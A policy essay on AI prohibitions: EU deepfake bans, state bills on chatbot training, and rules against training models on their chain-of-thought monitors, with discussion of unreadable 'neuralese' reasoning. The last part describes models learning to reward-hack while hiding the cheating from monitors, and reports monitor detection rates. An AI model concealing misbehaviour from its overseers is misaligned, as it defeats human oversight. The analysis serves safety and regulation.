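The public consultation ran for six weeks in the summer of 2025 and drew 547 responses, just over 10% of which proposed new prohibitions. This low share is weak evidence of satisfaction with the list, because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as content with the list. The Commission rejected, among other ideas, bans on voice clones in consumer products and on AI-generated personas in political messaging. It marked others for monitoring, including addictive design and AI companions, on which some American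 state legislators have already drafted bans.

One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure or compromise databases. The Commission thought existing law covered the risk well enough, pointing to EU cybersecurity legislation and a 2013 directive that makes attacks on computer systems a crime. It only flagged the proposal for further monitoring.

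This is an application of the second condition, but the Commission did not apply it evenly. Making sexual images of children is also a crime under an EU directive, yet the Commission found a potential gap for AI systems that generate them. Its explanation concerns only Article 5, where it says the existing entries on manipulation and vulnerability do not apply because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The same reasoning would leave a gap for malware, since a program that writes malicious code need not manipulate anybody either. The Commission probably treated the two differently because it had a large number of incidents involving intimate images to consider. The argument that criminal law punishes offenders but not toolmakers is a weaker explanation, because toolmakers matter at least as much in malware.

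### What happens to harm that has not occurred yet

Those incidents came mainly from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The database uses AI to collect reports of harm and near misses, mostly from news coverage. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The European Commission excluded almost half because they fell outside the AI Act or because other EU laws dealt with them. It also excluded incidents that separate parts of the Act would cover, and hypothetical incidents, meaning reports of a risk that had not yet harmed anyone. About 30% remained for closer analysis. Roughly two thirds of those, about 750 incidents, were relevant to the list of prohibited practices.

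Leaving out hypothetical incidents fits poorly with a list meant to prevent harm. It makes the method most sensitive to frequent, visible harms and least sensitive to rare catastrophes, for which waiting is most dangerous. A tool that undresses people in photographs shows up in the data early and often because it has many victims and attracts news coverage, while a system that could help someone design a pathogen may not show up until somebody uses it. The MegaSyn experiment, which generated a list of toxic molecules but did not make them, would presumably have been excluded.

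The exclusion has some merit. News stories about what AI might do are plentiful and easy to write, and counting them would mostly measure what journalists were worried about. The Commission also kept incidents in which harm had been "reasonably likely to occur", so a deepfake scam that a bank stopped at the last moment could still count. A government or a member of the public could also raise a future danger through the consultations, as one state did with malware.

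But the Commission says it took registered incidents into account when it decided that some of the proposals fell short of the threshold for a ban, so a danger with no registered incidents was at a disadvantage in the consultation as well. The Commission could have kept the hypothetical reports in a separate group and asked how severe and how plausible each danger was. The Act's criteria for the high-risk list already call for something like this, because they include the potential extent of harm as well as the current extent.

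### How intimate deepfakes came onto the list

The only addition to Article 5 so far is a ban on sexualised deepfakes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Then Grok, the chatbot on X, briefly let users make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays Politico's reporting, international outrage led to the ban, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, initiated the ban.

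Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green member who worked on the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. He had decided that legislators should ban the technology behind the images instead of reprimanding platforms. Parliament and the member states agreed on the package in May 2026, the same month the Commission's annual review described the gap. The review can hardly have prompted the amendment, and the incidents it analysed all predated the Grok affair.

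The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, added two entries to Article 5, both of which have applied since 2 December. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

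The recitals cite both harm and basic values. Legislators describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and refer to the "widespread use" of systems that make it. They object to synthetic child abuse material because it harms any child depicted and because they think it risks normalising abuse. The evidence of actual harm was strong but took years to accumulate. Entrevue dates the popularity of these tools to 2017 and reports that people have since downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times.

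The final wording does not cover some of what caused the outrage. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are not visible and they are not engaged in sexual activity. Point (ba) would therefore not cover an ordinary bikini picture of a politician, even if she found it humiliating.

### When safeguards take a system out of the ban

The regulation does not ban the technology, although Lagodinsky spoke of doing so. In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images, video or audio. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, confirms that capability alone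 does not trigger the ban. Some proposals for international red lines, by contrast, would limit the capability itself.

A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make the prohibited material, as with an app advertised as able to undress people in photographs. In the second, the system was built for something else, such as general image generation, but the prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable result of its design, training, capabilities or features, and people can reproduce that output without significant technical modification. The system is then illegal unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse once somebody observes or reports it.

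Recital 12 lists possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering what users ask for and what the system produces, detecting abusive accounts, and acting on complaints. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. William Fry thinks a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to meet this test.

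The article's wording, "reliably prevent", is stricter than "sufficiently reduce". If users made 100,000 attempts and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 100 images would still get through. A court that looked only at the article might call that unreliable, while the recital suggests that a provider with the best available filter could comply. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may adopt one of these readings, but if they are like its earlier guidelines on Article 5, they won't be binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation.

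An inspector can show that a prohibited output is reproducible by getting the same picture five times in a row. The provider has a harder task, because a red team's failure to bypass a safeguard doesn't prove that the safeguard works. The regulation partly allows for this by requiring the provider to consider only known or reasonably foreseeable misuse. In practice the provider will still need evidence, and William Fry advises keeping a documented assessment of foreseeable outputs, test results for the safeguards, and a process for handling reports.

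Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, because their developer can train them to refuse but can't watch how people use them or update copies already on other people's computers. The recital accounts for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. It does not settle what counts as a significant technical modification. Deleting a filter may take one line of code, while retraining a model to produce nudity takes data and some skill, so a regulator might well treat the two differently.

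Because a general image generator becomes lawful once its safeguards are good enough, the second test is effectively a release condition enforced with the penalties of a prohibition. Combining the two tests makes sense in terms of Anderljung and Hazell's ratios. An app that exists to undress strangers has almost no legitimate uses, so society loses almost nothing if it is banned completely. For a general image generator, which has many legitimate uses, a filter that stops most of the abuse without blocking those uses is far better than a complete ban.

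Under the second test, the provider of an image generator must have adequate safeguards even if making intimate fakes is only a minor function of the tool. The test therefore also avoids the kind of gap that the word "primary" leaves in Tennessee's voice-cloning law.

Neither test requires the system to be better than earlier tools. People could make fake nudes with ordinary photo-editing software long before generative AI, and a regulator need not measure how much easier the new systems make it. The ban on intimate images of adults does set a minimum level of performance, because it covers only realistic images. Recital 12 defines realism as showing a person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the likeness is imperfect. An app that could produce only cartoonish or physically impossible bodies would fall outside that ban.

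Consent complicates the first test. It is legal to offer a system that makes intimate images of people who have agreed, but under recital 12 the provider should build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that agreement. This partly addresses a complaint by the researcher Silvia Semenzin, reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. She argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to disprove it. The article also reports that Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, is concerned that victims will have to show that they are identifiable in the image.

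The test is narrower for deployers, which are people or organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with poor safeguards for its ordinary work does not break the rule if the generator produces a nude by accident. A teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate is not a deployer, and such private conduct remains a matter for national criminal law.

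Testers need some protection too, since a provider can't check its safeguards without trying to defeat them. The EU regulation's ban on child abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a defence of acting with a legal right to do so, and recital 13 extends this to red-teaming that assesses compliance with the ban. Testers' protection will therefore depend partly on the country they work in. WADA's rules make no such allowance for elite athletes in drug trials.

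### The first days of enforcement

The ban took effect only this week, so there is little evidence on enforcement. The European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, announced that the Commission had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The tv3.lt news report *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*, from Lithuania, explains that the answers could lead to an investigation and a fine, but that a request does not itself establish a breach.

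On the day the ban began, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but 81 members of the European Parliament have already called on the Commission to investigate.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, shares enforcement with national authorities. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems integrated into very large platforms and search engines. Grok probably fits both categories. National authorities supervise the rest, which is likely to include most small undressing apps built on another company's model. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium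 and Croatia had still not appointed their regulators, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

The fines are also better suited to deterring large companies than small ones. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore be fined at most €70,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may worry the site's operator more, but such an order is hard to enforce against an operator outside the EU.

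## Tennessee's attempt to make certain training a crime

The European Union's bans mostly apply when somebody supplies or uses a system. In December 2025 two Republican legislators in Tennessee, Senator Becky Massey and Representative Mary Littleton, introduced a bill that would have applied much earlier, while a developer was still training one. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to do any of eight things:

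1. encourage or otherwise support suicide;
2. encourage or otherwise support criminal homicide;
3. provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations;
4. develop an emotional relationship with someone, or otherwise act as a companion;
5. act as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional, or provide information as if it were one;
6. otherwise act as a sentient human, or mirror human interaction in such a way that a user would feel able to form a friendship or other relationship with it;
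7. encourage someone to isolate themselves from family, friends or caregivers, or to give it financial account details or other sensitive information;
8. simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or other mannerisms.

The legislature never passed this text, and in April 2026 it replaced the whole bill with an order for a study. But the original is a rare example of a proposed ban on a kind of training, and it shows what happens when the training's purpose is the only criterion for prohibiting it.

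The bill defines training as using data and other information to teach an AI system to "perceive, interpret, and learn from data", so that it can later make decisions based on the inputs it receives. This is broad enough to cover both pre-training and post-training. The definition also covers developing a large language model while knowing that it "will be used to teach the A.I.", which would include developing the teacher model in distillation.

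The bill's definition of a chatbot excludes smart speakers, bots used only for customer service or internal research, and video-game characters that talk only about the game. These exclusions might not have exempted such systems from the offence, which is training "artificial intelligence". The bill defines that term as more or less any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and gives chatbots as one example. A customer-service bot that isn't a "chatbot" would therefore still be artificial intelligence. A court might have honoured the exclusions anyway, since otherwise they would have no effect.

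AI governance specialist Dean Ball put the prison term at 15 to 25 years, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. An individual "aggrieved by a violation" could also have sued for actual losses or a flat $150,000, plus punitive damages. The court could have ordered the developer to stop operating the system and retrain it.

### Purpose as the only criterion

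A prosecutor would not have had to show that the developer released the system, that anyone talked to it or that anyone was harmed. On the most natural reading, the training did not have to work either, because the bill's definition of training requires only that the system will be able to make decisions and does not mention achieving any of the eight purposes. A start-up that trained a companion for widowers would have committed the felony even if the result was too stilted for anyone to use. There is some room to dispute this reading, because someone who says they trained a dog to sit usually means that the dog now sits.

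The bill would not have required proof that training for companionship improves a model, or that it makes a chatbot better at comforting or manipulating people than earlier chatbots.

The purpose of training can be easier to prove than its effect, because developers write instructions for the people who rate a model's answers and choose the examples for fine-tuning. An inspector who found a thousand sample conversations in which the model professes its love could act before the model was released, without needing a clinical trial to show how it affects users.

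The drawback is that harmful and useful training can have the same purpose. A medical school that trained an AI patient for students to practise on would be training AI to simulate a human being. A researcher might train a small model to encourage suicide in order to check that a filter blocks such messages. The researcher could be committing the same felony as someone who meant to release the model, unless a court applied the exemption for bots used only for internal research.

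Two of the eight prohibitions are in tension. Teaching a model to answer a suicidal user with sympathy is one way to stop it from encouraging suicide, but it is also training in emotional support. A new law in Washington state requires companion chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. To obey both states' rules, a developer might have had to train its model to respond only with the number of a crisis line.

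Unlike Tennessee's voice-cloning law, the training bill did not limit its purpose test to a "primary" purpose. It would therefore have covered models whose prohibited function was secondary, but it could also have made a developer a felon over a minor aim of a general-purpose model.

### What "knowingly" would have meant for a warm assistant

The main limit on the offence was the word "knowingly". In American criminal law, people generally act knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, or practically certain of the result, even if it is not their goal.

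Suppose a company trains a general assistant for homework, recipes and office work. Its raters prefer warm answers. When a user writes that his father has died and he can't finish a report, the company rewards the reply that offers condolences before helping with it. Thousands of users come to treat the assistant as a companion, although the company never advertised it as one.

The company has probably trained its assistant to provide emotional support, and it knows this, because the condolences are meant to comfort the user. The bill sets no minimum amount of support. The company has arguably also trained the assistant to simulate human mannerisms. Neither charge depends on how users later behaved.

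Whether the company knowingly trained a companion depends on what it knew at the time. When it trained the first version, it could say that it wanted the assistant to be polite and did not expect users to become attached. Before training the second version, it may have logs in which users call the assistant their best friend. If it then uses the same training, a prosecutor could argue that it knew users would become attached, which would make training that was lawful for the first version a felony for the second. Companies could protect themselves by not studying how people use their products, but they need such studies to discover whether users are being harmed.

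The word would have protected developers most in the cases where the harm is worst. Hardly any company sets out to build a chatbot that encourages suicide. When chatbots have allegedly done so, it has usually been an unintended result of training for something else, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer knew. It would therefore have been easier to prosecute a developer for deliberately training a chatbot to be kind than for accidentally training one to encourage suicide.

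The bill's supporters could reply that the ban on companions would have indirectly addressed those cases, because users are most easily harmed once they are attached to a chatbot. This causal claim is plausible, but the bill contains no findings to support it.

### The arguments over the bill

NewsNation's *Tennessee bill targets AI trained to hurt, manipulate people* reports that Littleton's bill followed accounts of victims, mainly children, whom chatbots and other technology had persuaded to commit crimes, injure themselves or take their own lives. Massey ran a centre for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities for 25 years before she entered the Senate.

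Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, supported the bill based on his own experience. In November 2025 he told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, escalated his paranoia and discouraged him from seeking human help. He blamed a design that imitates empathy to keep people engaged. If he is right, it makes sense to intervene in training, because that is when the developer chooses what to reward. But one person's account can't show how often this happens, or whether imitated empathy was the cause rather than, for example, a tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

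Critics objected that ordinary chatbot features would become felonies. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that simulating human conversation is the product itself, and that voice modes have been standard for more than two years. It adds that a company can't easily train a different model for each state, so Tennessee's rule could have changed products across the country. Going by the bill's text, the critics are right about emotional support and simulating a human being, since nearly every popular assistant does both.

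Some of their other arguments are weaker. The article cites the fact that about 72% of teenagers have tried AI companions as evidence that such use is mainstream and socially accepted. It may be, but a supporter of the bill could cite the same figure to show how many children are exposed. The article also says developers cannot train a model to converse well while excluding companionship. They probably can't exclude it completely, but they can train a model to decline romantic role-play or to suggest that a lonely user call a friend. A bill limited to systems that cultivate dependence would have avoided much of the criticism.

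### How the felony became a study

The Senate and House acted on the bill on 23 April 2026. The Senate first rewrote it so that an advisory council would study AI safety, according to Legilist's *SB 1493*, a bill-tracking page. The House then gave the study to TACIR, a state commission that researches policy for the legislature, and the Senate agreed. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* records votes of 27–0 in the Senate and 88–0 in the House, then 26–4 when the Senate accepted the House version. The governor signed the bill on 22 May as Public Chapter 1066. The law requires TACIR to report to the governor and both speakers by 31 January 2027.

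TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) confirms that the felony was removed. The legislature instead asked the commission to establish how large the risks are, how they arise from the models and from the way people use them, and which remedies would be effective and feasible. The original bill would have made certain training a crime without this evidence. TACIR planned to present a draft to its members this autumn and the final report at their January meeting.

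Several websites nevertheless state that the felony became law. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, calls it "the most aggressive line any legislature has drawn". The mistake is easy to make because SB 1493 did become law, and BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* still showed a summary of the felony after both chambers had passed the study.

Tennessee's legislators considered four chatbot bills that session, each with a different kind of rule. Massey and Littleton's bill was about the purpose of training. Legilist's *SB 1700* describes a capability rule that would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot "capable of" encouraging self-harm, among other things. The legislature turned that bill into a study too, which TACIR will begin when it finishes the first. A bill requiring safety plans and incident reports failed.

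The only one to impose a rule banned a practice. According to Healthcare Law Insights, it forbids developers and deployers from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. This overlaps with the fifth item on the felony list, but an enforcer needs only the advertisement, not proof of what the developer intended during training.

### Kansas and the alternatives

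A month after the Tennessee bill appeared, a committee of the Kansas Senate introduced a close copy. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 405* (2026) prohibits training for nearly the same eight purposes and defines training the same way, but does not make it a felony. It relies on civil suits, which Tennessee's bill also allowed, and lets both individuals and the attorney general bring them. A court could award the same $150,000 and add a fine of up to $50,000 for each violation.

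Without the felony provision, nobody would go to prison, but the case would be easier to prove because civil claims have a lower standard of proof. The liability could also be ruinous. If a thousand users each won the flat award over one chatbot, the developer would owe $150 million before any fines or punitive damages.

Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach testified for his state's bill on 9 February 2026. Kansas Reflector's *Bill targets emotional, sometimes dangerous interactions between Kansans and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited teenage suicides, a Topeka man who had used AI to make child sexual abuse material, and lawyers whose court filings contained cases that AI had invented. Of these examples, only the suicides correspond to anything on the list.

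A senator who is also an eye doctor asked about physicians who use an avatar of themselves to answer questions on their websites. Kobach, the bill's most prominent supporter, replied that this would probably violate the bill as written if the physician took no part in the conversation, and suggested that the committee might change the wording. Nobody at the hearing had described this use as harmful.

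NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, gave the example of companion apps that keep isolated elderly people socially connected. It also argued that "knowingly" is unworkable because no company can predict everything a language model will say. This objection seems misplaced because the bill concerns what a developer knowingly trains a model to do, and unpredictable outputs would help the developer's defence. The bill never reached a vote and died in committee on 10 April, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 405*.

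Ohio legislators proposed a test based on what the model does. Their House Bill 524 would let the attorney general fine companies up to $50,000 if their models are found to suggest or encourage self-harm or public violence, as NBC 4's *Lawmakers seek to create penalties for AI models that encourage suicide* (2026) reports. A transcript could be the main evidence, and a company's good intentions would not be a defense. The bill would not penalize a warm assistant unless it encouraged someone to do harm. It is difficult to decide how many bad replies among millions should count as a violation, because no developer can guarantee that there will be none.

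The GUARD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, also has a purpose test but protects only minors. According to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026), it would ban AI companions designed to simulate relationships with minors, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April. Companies could still train AI companions, and adults could still use them.

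## Training a model against the tools used to inspect it

The Tennessee and Kansas bills would have banned certain training based on the developer's purpose. AI researchers have proposed ruling out another kind because of its effect on oversight, whatever the developer intends. In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named it "the most forbidden technique". Long quotes the rule in full in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*. It says that developers should train a model only on its output, and never on the method that produced the output or on what people find when they inspect what the model is doing.

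Developers inspect models in two main ways. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. A probe is a small program that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer, and estimates whether, for example, the model is making something up. Mowshowitz's rule lets a developer use both to watch a model but not to reward it.

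### Why a rewarded measure stops being reliable

Suppose a developer is training a model to write code, and the model sometimes cheats by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The chain of thought often mentions the cheating, so a monitor can flag it. The developer then deducts points for every flag. Honest solutions now score well, but so do dishonest ones whose reasoning doesn't mention the cheating, so training reinforces both. The flags disappear whether the model stops cheating or only stops mentioning it, so the developer can no longer tell from the monitor which has happened.

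Similarly, when a government funds schools according to exam results, those results may rise without pupils learning more, but an inspector can still sit in on lessons. The most forbidden technique makes the inspection tool itself less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* mentions OpenAI research suggesting that such training can leave misbehaviour in place while making it harder to see.

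The reason to ban the technique is therefore that it evades oversight, as masking agents do in sport. How much it matters depends on how far people rely on the tool it damages, and they rely on the chain of thought a good deal. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI has said that monitoring the chain of thought helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model. Mint's *Caution* adds that the chain of thought helped researchers understand how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier this year.

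Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, accept in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses some misbehaviour, and they call the opportunity to monitor it "fragile". Monitoring is most useful against harm that takes long reasoning, because today's standard model designs can't reason at length without writing the steps down. It won't catch harm that a model can do without much thought.

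### The case for exceptions

In 2026 some safety researchers replied that the ban should not be categorical. Nobody can observe a model's intentions directly, so anyone who trains a model to behave well must reward some stand-in for good behaviour, such as people's ratings of its answers. On this view no stand-in is ruled out in principle, including one based on the model's internal workings. But the developer must check the result with another measure that was kept out of training and doesn't always fail when the first one does.

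Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, used probes to find claims that a model had probably made up, and rewarded the model for retracting or correcting them. With the probes also running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to make things up, and the probes still worked on it after training. As a precaution, the researchers applied the probes to an unchanged copy of the model reading the same text, so that training could not alter what the probes measured. The task was also favourable, because a model can easily score well with an honest answer by admitting that it doesn't know.

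The argument is weaker for the chain of thought. A developer can hold back probes that read other parts of the model, or build new ones after training. But if training moves the reasoning out of the text, no monitor that reads the text will find it, including one held back from training. People would also lose more in this case, because they can read a chain of thought themselves but can't make sense of raw activations.

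Another candidate for an exception is process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning and not only for the final answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body representing the largest AI developers, notes that process supervision might improve safety but may require training the chain of thought. It leaves open whether future research will favour the technique even if it makes monitoring somewhat less effective.

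A regulator could reasonably ban rewards based on the chain of thought but allow rewards based on probes only if the developer shows that a measure held back from training is independent of those probes. This would be hard to show because researchers don't yet know how often two measures fail together. Strictly, the rule on probes would then be a licence rather than a prohibition.

### Direct and indirect pressure

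Training puts direct pressure on the chain of thought when the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, as when a grader penalizes it. The pressure is indirect when the reward depends only on the output but the reasoning changes anyway. This can happen because the same model writes both, so habits it learns for the output carry over to the reasoning. A model may also pick up uninformative reasoning by training on an older model's outputs, and long reinforcement learning can make the wording drift away from ordinary English.

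Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that indirect pressure can seriously weaken monitoring of a model's reasoning. They trained models with rewards that differed from the instructions the models received, a common flaw because developers can't check every answer perfectly. Although nobody graded the reasoning, the models learned to break the instructions while their reasoning mostly still discussed how to follow them, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the violations on average. The study used mid-sized open models on three artificial tasks, and the size of the effect could be quite different in the most capable models.

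Direct and indirect pressure call for different rules. Legislators could deal with direct pressure by banning the technique of showing the chain of thought to any grader whose score affects training. An inspector could check this by looking at what the graders receive. A similar ban on indirect pressure would rule out most reinforcement learning, so legislators would need to require a test of the result instead. For example, they could require that a monitor reading the trained model's reasoning still catch a minimum share of known misbehaviour.

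The wording of the rule also determines whether developers could use a remedy that Yan and Hewitt tested. They identified what the faulty reward actually favoured and trained the models to mention it in their reasoning. The monitor then caught 85% of violations, though it also raised more false alarms about properly trained models. A rule against grading the chain of thought would permit this remedy, because the reward still depends only on the output, but a rule against shaping the chain of thought in any way would forbid it.

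### What developers have promised, and their mistakes

No large developer appears to have made an unconditional promise. OpenAI comes closest. In a May 2026 post reproduced by traeai (2026), the company wrote that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning (reasoning that shows unwanted aims) during reinforcement learning, but did not commit to continuing this practice. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers, "all else equal", to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. Korbak and colleagues ask only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

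OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they trained on the chain of thought by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's cases. A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, but it occurred near the end of training. For the older Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid the practice.

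OpenAI built a system to detect such mistakes and found several in its own past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of episodes. The company concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage, because it made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores and the model's score on a test of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) stayed roughly constant.

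Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining concern is about rare events. If one in a thousand of the affected episodes mentioned a wish for power, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 in every million episodes overall, too few to show up in the average score. But training is so extensive that even this could teach a model to stop mentioning such a wish, while its reasoning remained just as informative about everything else. Redwood puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

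In these cases, Anthropic and OpenAI broke their own intended practice without noticing, so a ban that applied only to developers who knowingly trained on the chain of thought would have missed most of what happened. Strict liability would have covered it, but would also have punished companies for disclosing their errors. A legislature could soften this by lowering the penalty for errors that a company finds and reports itself.

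### Proposals for a binding rule

No legislature appears to have taken up Mowshowitz's rule. The closest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Casar said the bill would ban models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people. It carries prison terms of up to 20 years and is unlikely to pass Congress.

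Such a ban concerns how the finished model behaves. Without a rule that also covers training, it might encourage the technique Mowshowitz warns against, because a developer afraid of prosecution could penalise every sign of deception that its monitor found. The model would then look compliant whether or not it was. The bill would give regulators full access to companies' systems and staff, so they could detect this more easily if they knew to look for it.

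*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online forum post, proposes a test based on outcomes. AI companies would agree to use a model internally only if it fails to carry out sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers do their best to draw out its abilities. The monitor could use any inspection technique the company uses in practice. The post suggests starting with a joint statement by the companies, perhaps with a call for government action.

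People who disagree about the chain of thought could still accept this test. A company that believes probes can replace readable reasoning would have to show that they can. But, as with all red-teaming, a pass may only mean that the testers were weak.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

Even without grading a model's reasoning, a developer can lose the ability to read it by building a model that has less need to write its reasoning down. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, perhaps 100 in the largest models. One pass through the stack produces one token, a word or part of a word. If a problem needs more steps than the stack has layers, the model writes an intermediate result into its chain of thought and starts another pass from there. A developer can instead build the model to feed its activations, the numbers its layers compute, directly back into the layers.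 Researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese", because it consists of thousands of numbers that nobody can reliably read.

The question became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which means it runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Mint, OpenAI said that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model.

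Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026). He co-wrote the 2025 paper that urged developers to protect monitorability, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

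The performance argument for unwritten reasoning is partly about cost, since looping lets a company get more out of a smaller, cheaper model. The theoretical argument is that a vector of thousands of numbers can carry more information than a word, so a model loses information each time it puts an intermediate result into words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the claim that, in the limit, unwritten reasoning is strictly more powerful than a chain of thought.

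The gain from a modest loop is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* cites an estimate from an AI model, Claude Fable, that doubling the layers by looping would gain 0.03 of a generation, while doubling them with new layers would gain about 0.25. One generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These figures are rough guesses, but new layers plausibly help more because they can store new knowledge and repeated layers can't. OpenAI's research, as Inc. Russia describes it, found that a small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. For now, the main drawback of readable reasoning may therefore be its cost to the company rather than a loss of capability.

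A rule that bans looping as a technique would be hard to justify. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The data pass through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, which nobody proposes banning. Oversight depends on how far a model can reason before it must write something readable, so a rule would need to limit that.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to calculate it. The measure is the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For an ordinary model it is roughly:

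Depth = layers × (4 × log₂ of the model's width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

The width is how many numbers represent each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the bracket comes to 86 and the depth to 8,600. Looping through all the layers twice would double the depth to 17,200. If the model instead passed its activations forward for 1,000 steps without writing anything, the depth would be 8.6 million. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so a legislator could set a limit well above current practice and still rule out long unwritten reasoning.

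The measure does not reflect most training choices, so a developer could train a model against its monitor without changing the figure. Redwood also considers the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, to be a flaw in the definition. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's lower monitorability comes from its depth, because OpenAI's researchers also point to training methods and the wish to save computing power. A list of prohibited techniques that aimed to protect the chain of thought would need separate entries for depth and for grading.

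### How an outsider could check

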